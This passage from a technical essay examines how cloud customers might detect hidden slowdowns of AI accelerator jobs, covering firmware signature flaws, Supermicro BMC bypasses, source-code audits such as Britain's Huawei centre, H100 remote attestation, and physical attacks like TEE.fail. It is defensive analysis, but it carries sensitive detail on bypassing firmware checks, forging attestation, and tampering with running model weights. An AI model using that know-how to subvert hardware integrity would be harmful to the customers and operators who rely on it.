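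Zen 1 went on sale in 2017, so the flaw remained in AMD's products for about seven years before Google reported it. The H100's start-up message contains a SHA-384 hash, and SHA-384 has no known weakness of this kind. But outsiders can see only that part of the H100's check, and AMD's mistake was in a part of its own check that was hidden from them.

### Supermicro's management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators start, monitor and repair the machine remotely. NVIDIA uses one in its DGX H100 servers and warns that an attacker who took over a BMC could be difficult or impossible to detect. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the BMC is also one way a hostile provider can interact with the GPU's configuration.

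The server maker Supermicro repeatedly had to correct the signature check on its BMC firmware. According to the firmware security company Binarly (2025), NVIDIA security researchers found the original problems, which included a memory error in the checking routine and a design flaw that let an attacker bypass the check with a modified firmware file. Supermicro released fixes in January 2025.

Binarly then found a way around the fix for the design flaw, and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. According to Ivanov (2025), an attacker could also use the second flaw to defeat the BMC's root of trust. The Hacker News (2025) explains that both flaws involved tables describing the contents of the firmware file. The check could rely on a false table in a part of the file that the signature didn't cover.

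Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that the fix for the similar flaw was also incomplete. An attacker could again install their own firmware, keep it in place through a BMC restart, and gain access to the server's main operating system. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* lists two new flaws in the signature check, each with a severity of 7.2 out of 10. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, gives the corrected release for one affected board and recorded no known exploitation in mid-January. Ivanov's third article on the subject, *Have you patched?* (2026), is relevant even to owners who installed the first two rounds of fixes.

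Supermicro's signatures were sound, but the check didn't always apply them to the data that the BMC later used. FAARM avoids at least one version of this problem because its signature covers both the firmware and the manifest that describes it.

The security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* (August 2026). runZero also found 86,000 BMCs reachable from the internet. A careful cloud provider would keep its BMCs on a private network, so the exposed ones probably belong mostly to smaller operators.

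Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates a signature flaw of this kind on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges on the BMC. The provider, unlike an outsider, has these privileges from the start. A hacked BMC couldn't make an H100 accept firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign, but it could probably change the GPU's settings or report false temperatures and power readings. A customer investigating a slow job therefore shouldn't rely on the BMC's readings alone.

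### After the check

Secure boot checks code when the device loads it, but an attacker may be able to interfere later. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, demonstrated this for AI models in October 2026. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. In one example, researchers altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, after the model had loaded. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports that such attacks can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

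Eclypsium's report calls the difference between the verified files and the running model an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). A check on the model's files would have found nothing wrong, because the files on disk never changed. The attacker does need control of a sufficiently privileged component. The host machine is the easiest target, according to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), but firmware, memory controllers and management processors can all affect a running model.

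The demonstration changed a model's answers, and someone checking them might notice. With the same access, an attacker could probably lower a clock limit or give another program more GPU time. Neither change would alter the files or the answers.

On an H100 in normal mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. Confidential mode blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues measured the effect by reading the GPU's whole 16 MB register area, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero. Only 1,042 locations returned other values, compared with about 8% of the area in normal mode.

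The researchers couldn't determine what most of those 1,042 locations do, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the specifications. They asked NVIDIA to explain why the locations need to stay open. Some may be harmless status readings. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones a host could change.

Gu and colleagues found another weakness in the messages between the driver and the GSP. Confidential mode encrypts the commands but not the data that tracks the queue. A hostile host could alter that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands without being able to read them. The GSP would still be running the firmware that NVIDIA signed, but it wouldn't receive the commands as the customer's driver sent them. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the queue data as well.

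Some changes don't require an attack. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each of the device's "knobs" has a current value and a stored value for later starts. A provider could therefore store a new setting, restart the GPU and pass every signature check.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check works, a valid signature proves that someone with access to the vendor's signing key approved exactly this code. The chip can't determine whether that person was an engineer releasing a routine update, an employee acting alone or an intruder who had reached the signing system.

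Vendors also have ordinary commercial reasons to approve code that holds hardware back. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a card it made for cryptocurrency miners, contains the same kind of chip as the A100 but offered far less computing power and memory. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) presented a way to unlock 200 trillion operations per second and 64 GB of memory on the card, five years after NVIDIA announced its mining line. Buyers knew the card was restricted, so this wasn't a secret slowdown, but it shows how long a vendor's restriction can last on hardware that other people own.

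If NVIDIA put a rule in GSP-RM that slowed large training runs, the FSP would still accept the FMC and the FMC would still accept GSP-RM, even if every failure described above were fixed. If the chip also enforced a minimum firmware version and NVIDIA raised it with this release, customers who noticed the slowdown couldn't go back to the earlier, faster firmware.

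## Auditing closed firmware

An auditor looking for a firmware rule that slows certain jobs has to examine the code or watch how the chip behaves, because a signature check can't reveal such a rule. In a source review, the vendor shows the auditor its source code under a confidentiality agreement. In reverse engineering, the auditor works out what a program does from its binary or from its exchanges with the rest of the system. In black-box testing, the auditor runs chosen jobs and records what happens, without examining the code.

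| Method | What the auditor receives | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source review | Source code, design documents, access to engineers | Reads the code and tries to rebuild the shipped binary from it | What the firmware does, if the source is complete and matches the binary |
| Reverse engineering | The binary, a chip, any open drivers | Translates the binary into readable instructions, or records its traffic | What the examined parts do |
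| Black-box testing | A chip or a rented machine | Runs jobs and times them | How the chip treated those jobs at that time |

### Britain's review of Huawei's source code

The best-documented source review covers telecoms equipment rather than accelerators. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Its staff look for security flaws in the Huawei products that British network operators use. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its work programme. An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014, and in later years the head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

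Each side took precautions. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, government security teams approved the site, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei and mostly found small lapses. In 2019, for example, three reports reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had formally received them (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020).

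The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, about one staff-year each. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them. The review was clearly effective at finding faults, and a large chip vendor could easily afford the cost. The centre had much more trouble showing that the code it read was the code running in British networks.

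### Matching the source to the binary

An auditor can confirm that they have read the right source code by compiling it and checking that the result matches the binary customers run. The Oversight Board called this match "binary equivalence". It allowed differences that someone could explain, such as a build date stored in the file.

HCSEC first attempted this in 2011. It couldn't succeed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and sent the code again during 2017. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report, all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

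So for years a well-funded team with high security clearance had been reviewing incomplete source. There is no sign that Huawei was hiding anything, but a vendor that wanted to hide a slowdown could leave out the file containing it. Reviewers could read everything else carefully and find nothing. Trying to rebuild the binary would expose the omission if the build process were reliable enough not to cause mismatches itself.

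Huawei's wasn't. It worked with HCSEC on four products from different parts of the company, and after a great deal of effort they had one that they could build repeatably. No British operator could then deploy that version, because it depended on versions of other software that weren't in use in Britain. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report lists the causes of the wider problem:

- The virtual machines that Huawei used for building contained leftovers from earlier builds.
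- Some build tools could produce different output from the same source, or changed their optimisations according to settings on the machine.
- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.
- HCSEC couldn't easily recreate many of the build environments.

HCSEC and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch. The Board pointed out that matching the source to the binary gives no assurance about the quality or security of either.

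HCSEC had verified eight builds by the 2020 report, nine years after its first attempt. The HCSEC Oversight Board still called the work a "bespoke project", because Huawei did it specially for Britain and its normal build process didn't produce matching binaries. HCSEC also had to analyse different code for each operator. In 2019, four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station.

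The centre also depended on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020, the hardware for six of its nine requests arrived late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). By then, Huawei had promised binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

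Outsiders can't easily tell whether Huawei kept that promise. Nearly two years after the 2021 report, the government had not published another, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has ended the oversight committee's work and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

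A similar centre for accelerators would have an easier job in one respect, since the same signed GSP firmware can serve many customers. But new releases come with new drivers, so reviewers would have to repeat the comparison for each release. They would also need a build process that produces the same binary every time, which is easier to plan from the start than to add later.

### Reviews that vendors commission

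No government appears to run such a centre for AI chips. The nearest scheme is SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), launched in 2023 by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The group's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* includes GPUs among the devices whose firmware or microcode needs this kind of assurance.

Approved security companies do the reviews. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes how one of them, NCC Group, does this. The vendor provides internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer first writes or checks a threat model, a description of who might attack the device and how. A basic review looks for vulnerabilities within a component, often by reading the source code. A broader one also covers how components interact, and the most demanding adds physical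 attacks. In one recent job, NCC Group disturbed a device's main chip while it was running to try to make it skip the checks in secure boot, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

A SAFE review gives the vendor a detailed, confidential report rather than a pass or fail result. The vendor works on the problems and can ask the reviewer to test the fixes. IOActive (2026), another reviewer and a co-creator of the method, offers a signed short-form report for publication, which identifies the reviewed firmware by version and hash and lists any remaining issues. The reviewer can refuse to issue the short-form report if the vendor has provided too little information, but publishes nothing unless the vendor asks.

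Few of these reports concern AI chips. Microsoft named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a published short-form audit, for its Instinct MI300X GPUs, which appear to be the only AI accelerators covered so far. AMI, which writes firmware for servers, published reports in 2024 on its start-up firmware and its management controller firmware. The report on controller firmware is also useful to GPU customers, because a compromised controller could interfere with the GPU's settings.

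SAFE originally covered how reviewers should examine a device, but not what vendors should build. In January 2026, a companion standard, S.O.L.I.D., added specific security requirements for each kind of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. These should make the results for different devices easier to compare.

Even a thorough SAFE review could miss silent deprioritisation, because reviewers look for ways an attacker could compromise the device. A slowdown the vendor wrote deliberately isn't a vulnerability in that sense, and a reviewer who noticed the code might reasonably regard it as a product feature. Large customers could ask for a threat model that includes the vendor itself, but the vendor would still decide whether to publish the result.

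NCC Group's 2023 review of AWS Nitro had a similar limit. Amazon Web Services runs its rented servers on Nitro, a combination of custom circuit boards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. Amazon claimed, among other things, that its employees could not log in to a Nitro host and that no administrative interface could reach customers' data there. NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claims.

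This is useful evidence about who can read a customer's data, although a design review can't rule out mistakes in the code. Amazon's claims didn't cover how much computing time each customer receives. An operator could slow a customer's virtual machine without logging in to its host or reading its data.

### Inferring what closed engines do

An auditor can obtain some of the code without the vendor's help. Anyone can download the firmware for NVIDIA's GSP, a RISC-V processor whose instruction set is public. If a binary isn't encrypted, standard tools can translate it into readable instructions, but without the names and comments that make source code understandable. The files can also be large. One set of GSP firmware that NVIDIA contributed to Linux came to 62 MB.

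GrammaTech's *REAGRIND* describes a specialised commercial tool that analyses GPU programs and firmware, including NVIDIA's start-up, Falcon and GSP code. The tool can also insert instructions into a GPU program to observe it while it runs. GrammaTech has tested this on NVIDIA's T4 and A100, which are both older than the H100. It lists what the tool can do but gives no examples of what the tool has found in a vendor's firmware.

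Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the H100's confidential mode. They couldn't look inside the GPU's security engines, so they recorded what went in and out. They added logging to NVIDIA's open drivers to see which engine each function contacted. For the closed CUDA software, they substituted modified versions of libraries it used and recorded the calls. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more technical detail than its public papers but use broad legal language.

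The encryption keys were especially informative. At start-up, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different channels. The researchers listed all 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for the SEC2 security processor and 32 for the eight copy engines that move data. Each key's name indicates the engine and usually the direction in which the data travels. All of SEC2's keys are for data sent to it from the CPU, which fits the researchers' conclusion that SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it.

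The researchers also ran a test program that deliberately caused memory errors, and they traced the resulting error reports from the GSP to the driver. They logged 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP and found that the largest took noticeably longer, so a hostile host could learn something about a transfer's size from its timing.

The researchers scanned the H100's register area in confidential mode and found 1,042 locations that still returned values, but they couldn't tell what most of them do. Nearly all the other locations returned zeros. In normal mode, about 80% of the reads had produced error codes, and nearly all of those also became zeros in confidential mode. The mechanism that keeps out a hostile host therefore also makes auditing harder, because an auditor can't tell a protected register from an address with nothing behind it.

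The researchers identified six paths by which data moves between the CPU and the GPU, and could assess five of them. The sixth carries CUDA's own work, including customers' computations. It runs through closed software, and the researchers offered only what they called "reasoned speculation" about its protection.

The study barely addresses selective slowing because Gu and colleagues were studying secrecy and integrity. An auditor could start from the 1,588 command types they decoded, pick out those that affect clocks or scheduling, and check when the driver sends them. That might catch a slowdown that the driver requests, but firmware on the GSP could slow a workload without a command from the driver. The tests also covered only two driver releases and one version of the GPU's start-up firmware, and NVIDIA can change all of these.

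### Reading x86 microcode

CPU microcode is harder still to audit, because vendors keep even its instruction format secret. Koppe and colleagues, in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2017), worked out much of the format for AMD's old K8 and K10 processors. Those chips lacked a strong signature check on updates, so the researchers could change parts of an update, load it and observe how the processor's behaviour changed. They also photographed the built-in microcode with an electron microscope. To show they understood the format, they wrote malicious microcode that a web page could trigger.

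Intel encrypts its microcode updates. Ermolov, Goryachy and Sklyarov exploited a flaw to unlock Intel's internal debugging mode on Goldmont, a family of low-power chips. They then extracted the microcode and the key that decrypts its updates. *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello et al., 2023) later presented tools for decompiling and tracing Goldmont's microcode. More recently, the EntrySign flaw let researchers load test microcode on modern AMD CPUs.

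All of this work depended on weaknesses in how AMD and Intel protected their chips, and without those weaknesses outsiders would know much less about the microcode. An auditor can't plan on finding such a weakness in the next accelerator, and a responsible vendor will fix any that researchers report. A vendor that wanted outside scrutiny would therefore have to provide access itself, for example through a debugging mode on a few chips that it supplies only to auditors.

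### What AI changes

Much of reverse engineering is slow, repetitive work, such as naming thousands of functions, guessing how a program arranges its data, and comparing one release with the next. Language models are well suited to this work. The clearest example from 2026 on AI hardware is nvdriver, the AI-assisted replacement for NVIDIA's core kernel module.

It is harder to say how much AI would speed up a firmware audit. No published study seems to compare audits of accelerator firmware with and without AI, and nvdriver is an imperfect guide. A driver runs on the CPU, where developers can change a line and see at once whether the GPU still works. They can't do that with GSP firmware, because the chip would reject the altered copy.

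A driver is finished when it works, even if its developers never understood some of the original. An auditor looking for a hidden rule has to keep going, because the rule could be in the part that nobody understood. AI should help with this too, by making it realistic to read all 62 MB of those firmware files. After the first full reading, an auditor could use AI to study only the changes in each new release. But AI can't read code that nobody has extracted or decrypted.

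### Searching for a hidden trigger

Black-box testing avoids these problems because the auditor doesn't need the code. It is good at detecting a slowdown that is always on, but very bad at detecting one triggered by a secret signal.

Suppose the firmware starts slowing jobs only after it receives a command containing one particular 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so an auditor testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. A thousand chips testing in parallel at that rate could finish in about seven months, but the trigger's designer could cancel that speedup by making the number ten bits longer.

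A billion trials a second is also optimistic, because the auditor has to check whether the chip has slowed down. The slowest throttle in Ma and Forzani's simulations took about 57 microseconds to reach its full effect. If the auditor waited that long after each number, a year of testing would cover about 0.000003% of the possibilities. The auditor could send many numbers before each check, but that helps only if the slowdown stays on once triggered. If the trigger is a message signed with the vendor's private key, as Ma and Forzani suggest, guessing won't work at any speed.

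A trigger is easier to find by testing if the target's own work sets it off. A rule meant to slow large training runs has to act during those runs, so an auditor can test for it by running some. If 300 randomly chosen jobs of that kind all ran at full speed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the chip slows fewer than 1% of such jobs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

That figure assumes that the firmware can't distinguish a test from real work. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Firmware could similarly act only after a job had run for a week, or only on boards with certain serial numbers, and an auditor testing eight GPUs for an afternoon wouldn't meet either condition.

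### Which code to read first

A few days spent reading the right part of the code can achieve more than centuries of guessing the secret number, because the firmware must compare incoming commands with that number somewhere. The comparison appears in the program as an ordinary condition, whether the number has 64 bits or 640.

To slow only certain jobs, firmware has to read something that distinguishes them and then change something that affects their speed, so an audit can focus on the code that does this. The firmware could identify a job from its channel number, performance counters or power draw, the board's serial number, or an outside message. To affect speed, it could change clock and power limits, time slices, cache settings or the number of cores in use.

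The settings that affect speed are probably the better place to start, because there are fewer of them. The auditor finds every instruction that changes one of these settings and works backwards to the conditions under which it runs. With the source code, this is mostly searching, but an auditor who has only the binary must first learn which register controls each setting.

Most of the code an auditor finds will be legitimate. Power management, for example, has to measure the load and lower the clock when the chip gets too hot. The auditor can ask whether the code needs each piece of information it reads for its stated purpose. Code that lowers the clock has good reason to read the temperature, but reading a serial number needs an explanation. In Tenstorrent's firmware, an auditor might ask who can send the message that switches on the kernel throttler. On NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate cards, this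 method would have led an auditor fairly directly from the reduced speed to the code that recognised Ethereum mining.

The same approach works for the cloud provider's scheduler. The auditor would look for rules that set priority based on the customer's identity, and compare them with the terms of the contracts.

A determined vendor could still get past this kind of review by putting the rule in the chip's circuits, or by planting a memory error that let someone load the rule later. HCSEC's reviewers found many accidental errors of that kind, and a deliberate one could look the same. So a targeted review should supplement an ordinary search for vulnerabilities, but it is a good use of the first few weeks.

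### Security and trade secrets

Vendors can object that opening their firmware to inspection would help attackers and competitors. The worry about attackers has some basis. HCSEC found serious and sometimes elementary errors in equipment already running in British networks, and publishing the code before Huawei fixed them would have been dangerous.

Reviewers can keep what they read confidential. HCSEC normally reported each problem to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report, the British authorities delayed giving Huawei the full details of a vulnerability of national significance so that operators could protect themselves first. SAFE reviewers also keep their detailed findings confidential.

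Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. An old principle of cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. AMD's microcode check broke that rule by using a published example key. A confidential review by a competent cryptographer might well have caught the mistake before the first chip went on sale. A well-funded attacker can still reverse-engineer closed code, and secrecy probably deters auditors more, since they usually have less money and have to stay within the law.

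Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing firmware than to letting auditors review it. Firmware can reveal to competitors how a chip works and how its vendor gets good performance from it. But Huawei gave a centre of British government-cleared staff access to its source code for years. Verdict quotes an explanation that the arrangement was meant to protect Huawei's intellectual property. Huawei had an unusually strong incentive to agree, since its place in the British market depended on the government's confidence. NVIDIA's customers have less leverage while they are competing for its chips.

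A vendor might offer to show only the code that handles scheduling and power. That would protect most of its secrets and suit an auditor looking for a slowdown, but it would recreate the problem HCSEC had until 2017, because the auditor couldn't be sure the remaining code never changes the clock. A better compromise is to let reviewers read and rebuild everything on the vendor's premises, and limit what they can publish. Their public statement could give the hash of the binary, the kinds of behaviour they looked for, and whether their rebuilt copy matched, without revealing how the firmware works.

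## What remote attestation tells a cloud customer

An auditor can review a release of H100 firmware and publish its hash. Remote attestation then lets a customer who rents an H100 find out whether the chip loaded that release. A program called a verifier checks the GPU's signed report. The verifier can run on the customer's own computer or anywhere else the customer trusts.

### Attesting an H100

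During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the fuses of each GPU, and nobody can change it later. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for this device identity key, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key. It derives this key at start-up from the fused secret and hashes of some of its firmware, and signs a certificate for the key with its identity key. If that firmware were altered, the GPU would derive a different attestation key and couldn't sign reports with the genuine firmware's key.

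Gu and colleagues followed the rest of the process by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and verifier:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its identity. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it.
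3. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online revocation service whether each certificate is still valid.
4. It requests the report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also names the versions of the driver and the start-up firmware.
5. Using those version names, the verifier downloads two lists of reference values, the hashes that a correct GPU should report. NVIDIA signs these lists, and the verifier checks their certificates too.
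6. It compares the records with the reference values. If there is a mismatch, the GPU fails. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and start work.

Engineers call each hash in the report a measurement, but it measures nothing about speed.

The report also has to be fresh, or a provider could replay one from before it changed the firmware. To prevent this, whoever requests the report sends a new random number, and the GPU includes the number in what it signs.

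A GPU running an old release can still pass, because the verifier downloads the reference values for whichever version is listed in the report. Unless NVIDIA has revoked those values, the GPU would fail only under a rule set by the customer, such as a minimum version number.

### Joining the GPU's report to the CPU's

The GPU's report doesn't establish what software is sending the GPU its commands. For that, the customer needs the CPU's report on the confidential virtual machine. Intel's technology for such machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

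*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how the security company CENSUS tried to check both reports on Google Cloud. Google had given CENSUS early access to machines with H100 GPUs and Intel CPUs. A TDX virtual machine produces a local report that outsiders can't verify. It passes this report to a small Intel-signed program outside the virtual machine, which turns it into a signed "quote" that they can verify. The quote contains hashes of Intel's TDX software, the virtual machine's start-up firmware and what the virtual machine loaded afterwards. It also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set to any value.

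Those 64 bytes made the join possible. Intel offers a combined check of CPU and GPU, but it didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS built its own:

1. The customer sends a random number to the virtual machine. The virtual machine creates a new certificate, puts the random number and a hash of the certificate into the 64 bytes, and obtains a quote.
2. The customer checks the quote and its hashes, and now knows that the certificate belongs to a virtual machine running the expected software.
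3. The customer opens an encrypted connection using that certificate and asks the virtual machine to attest its GPU. The virtual machine does so and returns a signed token with the result.
4. The customer validates the token and uploads the job over the same connection.

In this arrangement, the virtual machine chooses the random number for the GPU's report and passes on the result. The customer therefore depends on the virtual machine's software to query the right GPU and to refuse work if the check fails. A remote customer can't rely on the GPU's "ready" state, because the attestation report doesn't include it.

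CENSUS also found that the GPU's report doesn't verify the driver's code. The report includes hashes of the start-up firmware, the fuse settings and the firmware that the driver loaded, but it gives only the version of the driver itself. A tampered driver could interfere when the virtual machine and the GPU set up their encrypted session, and every record in the GPU's report would still be correct. The customer has to check the driver on the CPU side, for example by having Linux hash each file when loading it.

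A hash is most useful to someone who can compute it independently. CENSUS built its own Linux image, so it could predict some of the hashes in the quote exactly. It also rebuilt Intel's quote-signing program from public source code and got a matching hash. Google provides a tool for checking the virtual machine's start-up firmware but not the firmware's source code, and CENSUS found no way for outsiders to rebuild the TDX software. For both, a customer can only compare the hashes with values that Google and Intel supply.

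Later hardware should leave less of the join for customers to build themselves. Gu and colleagues describe a planned feature called Trusted I/O, in which a trusted component on the CPU's side checks the GPU's identity and hashes, and the virtual machine then decides whether to admit the GPU to its protected memory. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, included early support for it. But according to Gu and colleagues, the notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver show that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used the older method, which passes encrypted data through unprotected memory.

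### Whom the customer has to trust

| What the customer relies on | Who supplies it | What could happen if it were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The GPU's identity key and certificates | NVIDIA | A fake GPU could pass |
| The GPU's firmware, including the part that writes the report | NVIDIA | The report could list code that isn't running |
| Reference values for the GPU | NVIDIA | Firmware with an unwanted rule would match |
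| Revocation service for the GPU | NVIDIA | A stolen key would remain valid |
| The CPU's signing keys and isolation | Intel or AMD | An unprotected machine could pass as a confidential one |
| The virtual machine's start-up firmware | Cloud provider | It could interfere before the customer's software starts |
| The software in the virtual machine | Customer, or a supplier the customer chooses | It could pass on another GPU's result |

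NVIDIA also runs a service that verifies the attestation, so a customer can leave the whole check to the company that made the chip. NVIDIA's documentation presents attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". That description is fair if the customer is worried about the cloud provider, but not if the customer is worried about NVIDIA.

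CENSUS found that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies each processor's signing key. Intel could therefore alter an attestation quote and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but a customer can't rule it out by checking signatures.

An independent verifier can replace the vendor's verdict service. CENSUS compared Intel's service, which returns a signed judgement on a quote, with checking the quote directly against Intel's published certificates. The direct check took more work but didn't require trusting another party. Customers who use the service should still compare its answer with the original quote, since CENSUS found and reported a bug in it during testing.

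Besides repeating the vendor's check, a verifier that served many customers could refuse old releases, keep every list of reference values NVIDIA had published, and accept only firmware that an auditor had reviewed. It could also compare reports between customers. If NVIDIA signed special firmware for one customer's GPUs, the hashes would differ from everyone else's, and their pooled reports would show the difference even though every signature was valid. To avoid this detection, a vendor that wanted to slow one customer would have to put the rule for doing so in the firmware that everybody receives, where more people could find it.

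An outside verifier must still rely on NVIDIA for the identity keys, because only NVIDIA knows which keys it burned into its chips. The verifier also can't tell what a hash of closed-source code represents, and it will learn of a stolen GPU key only if NVIDIA discloses the theft.

### Physical attacks on attestation keys

Attestation assumes that the signing keys never leave the hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between a CPU and its memory and recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, they could sign valid quotes for unprotected software. They also recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

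The TEE.fail attack used equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), it came weeks after two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which targeted the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, which current servers use.

Once the researchers could forge the CPU's quote, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and run AI workloads without protection while passing the check. They didn't need to extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Trust in the GPU's report depends on the CPU's quote, because a customer who can't trust the quote can't know what software fetched the report. A dishonest provider could presumably use the same trick to show a customer one GPU's report and run the job on a slower GPU.

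Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside what their products protect against. According to SC Media, neither planned to issue a fix. Intel indicated that a microcode update couldn't change the memory encryption in existing CPUs, so the weakness will probably last as long as the hardware.

The vendors' position is consistent with their documentation, which relies on the operator to keep servers physically secure. But many customers use confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have since begun to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or plan to accept only particular CPUs in known locations. With either method, the customer again has to trust whoever controls the building.

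A large cloud provider would take a considerable risk by having its staff attach recording equipment to customers' servers, so the attack seems more worrying with small or anonymous operators.

### Starving a job that passes attestation

A provider can slow a job without forging attestation evidence, because confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability. Intel's security specification for Linux on TDX puts denial of service out of scope because the host fully controls the virtual machine's resources.

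It would be hard to design a cloud in which the hardware guaranteed a virtual machine its processor time. The provider has to be able to pause a virtual machine to repair the server, share the server between customers or stop serving someone who hasn't paid.

A cloud provider can slow a customer's job without changing the result of remote attestation. For example, after the customer's virtual machine and GPU pass every check, the hypervisor could halve the virtual machine's CPU time, leaving the GPU waiting for commands much of the time. Repeating the attestation would give the same result, because the code and its hashes haven't changed. The provider could also slow the job through its network or storage without leaving a trace in the attestation report.

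Attestation can still help a customer who suspects a slowdown. It shows that the GPU is the model the customer paid for, as long as nobody has forged the attestation quote, and it rules out firmware from anyone but the vendor. Because every GPU has its own identity key, the customer can also tell when the provider has moved a job to a different chip. A customer who kept speed records for each chip could then tell whether a GPU had always been slow or had become slower.

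### Metering inside a TEE

A TEE could also sign a record of the resources a job received. Researchers first worked on this to settle billing disputes. *VeriCount*, by Tople, Park and colleagues, notes that providers and clients both have an incentive to misstate how much the client used, so both need a neutral meter. The designs that followed used Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects part of one program (an "enclave") instead of a whole virtual machine.

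An SGX enclave can't reliably time a job by reading a clock at the start and end. The operating system can delay requests for the trusted time, which pass through it. The processor's cycle counter is faster, but the hypervisor can falsify its values. The operating system can also freeze an enclave between any two instructions and resume it an hour later, and the code inside won't detect the pause.

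*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) works around these problems for services that run short functions on demand. Its timer runs alongside the customer's function on the same processor core, repeating a loop that takes a known number of processor cycles and adding one tick after each repetition. During each repetition, the processor monitors the memory area where the function's state is saved if the host interrupts it. An interruption changes that memory, which cancels the current tick, and the timer waits until the function resumes. At the end, the enclave signs the total number of ticks. On five benchmarks, the system slowed programs by an average of 5.3%, or 6.3% with encryption and a signed receipt.

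The total is a lower bound on the time that the function ran, so a provider can't use it to overcharge. But it excludes pauses, so if the host suspends a ten-second function for an hour, the meter still records ten seconds at most. Alder and colleagues assumed that a provider would never want to interrupt the timer because that would reduce the bill, but a provider trying to delay a particular customer might accept the reduction.

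The same lower bound could still help detect a slowdown if the customer compared it with their own clock. If a function took 100 seconds by that clock and the signed total corresponds to 95 seconds at the processor's normal speed, the function must have received at least 95% of the processor cycles it was due. If the total corresponds to only 50 seconds, the host may have paused the function, lowered the processor's clock speed or interrupted the timer, and the customer would have reason to ask the provider for an explanation. The meter would not detect a slowdown in memory, because a processor also uses cycles while waiting for data.

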